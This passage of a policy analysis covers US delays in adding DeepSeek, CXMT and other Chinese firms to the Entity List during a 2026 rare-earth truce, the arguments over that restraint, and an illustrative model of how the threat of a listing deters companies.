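As of early December, BIS had still not published the entries for DeepSeek and CXMT. On November 16 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick before he travelled to China with Trump. She accused his department of having "resisted efforts to restrict companies flagged as national security threats" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Tells Lutnick*, 2026). She also complained about Chinese companies renting American chips abroad and about the delay over Megaspeed. BIS acted on both complaints within a week.

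The administration has therefore been much more cautious about the Entity List than about its other tools. While the entries for DeepSeek and CXMT were pending, BIS sent letters that stopped equipment sales to some of Hua Hong's factories, OFAC blocked Hengli's refinery, and the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list.

### Is the restraint worth it?

Supporters of restraint can argue that Washington should delay some listings until a rare-earth cutoff would do less harm. Country-wide controls already restrict the advanced chips and equipment that DeepSeek and CXMT want most, so listing them would mainly cut off their access to ordinary goods. Waiting lets American factories keep getting magnets while companies such as MP Materials build alternatives.

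Critics answer that Beijing has learned to get its way by threatening to cut off supplies. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule within five weeks of China announcing its October controls. "Trade policy is overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool," Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters. Analysts cited in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from his three meetings with Xi in 2026.

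Washington appears to face further pressure to give way. After visiting China in May, shortly after the prohibition order, Trump said he was considering lifting the sanctions on the five refineries, according to media reports cited by Morrison Foerster. The two-month extension also gives Beijing another chance to make demands in January, though Washington can do the same because its own suspensions expire too.

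The events of November suggest that Washington has more freedom to act than it has used. BIS announced the remote-access rule on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a House committee chairman praised the rule as a message to Beijing. On November 23, BIS listed Megaspeed and a subsidiary of Alibaba. The next day, China extended its suspension of the gallium ban. Beijing may have seen measures against data centres and companies outside China as less provocative than listing CXMT would have been, and it may still respond when the truce expires. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new curbs to test the truce.

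The case for restraint is strongest for CXMT, a national champion whose listing Beijing would probably punish, and much weaker for small companies that supply parts for Russian drones. One of Reuters' sources argued that listing such companies matters even more to American suppliers, who may know nothing about them. BIS could publish those names first and see how Beijing reacts.

### What an unused power to list still deters

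A threat of listing affects a company's conduct only if the company can lower its risk by behaving well. Suppose a company gains G from buying smuggled chips, and a listing would cost it C. Its chance of being listed is p₁ if it buys them and p₀ if it does not. The threat deters it when

(p₁ − p₀) × C > G

The figures in this example are illustrative, with C at $100 million for both companies:

| Company | p₀ | p₁ | Largest gain the threat can deter |
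|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firm whose listing the committee has approved | 40% | 42% | $2 million |
| Malaysian data-centre operator with no record of violations | 1% | 31% | $30 million |

Chinese firms face a far greater risk of being listed than non-Chinese firms, but the threat deters them much less. Whether BIS publishes a Chinese firm's listing depends mainly on trade talks, so good behaviour would hardly help. The firm's best response is to prepare for being listed, as CXMT has done by stockpiling chipmaking tools.

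The Malaysian operator can still avoid a listing by turning away suspicious customers. The Megaspeed entries made the threat of a listing more credible, which may matter more than their effect on Megaspeed.

An unpublished listing can also deter American suppliers. After Reuters named DeepSeek and CXMT, a careful supplier had reason to avoid long contracts with them, much as suppliers in the New York Fed study dropped some unlisted Chinese customers. Reuters did not name most of the other companies, so this effect does not extend to them. Philip Luck of CSIS told Reuters that the lack of new listings was probably allowing American technology to reach adversaries.

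The withheld entries may also discourage Beijing from ending the truce, because BIS could publish more than 100 of them in a day if China restored its rare-earth controls. But this threat weakens as the companies build up stocks and find Chinese suppliers, and China's weakens as new magnet factories open elsewhere. A long truce therefore favours whichever country replaces the other's goods faster. Delay probably helps China more in the short run, because CXMT can stockpile ordinary American parts within months, while a new rare-earth refinery usually takes years to build.
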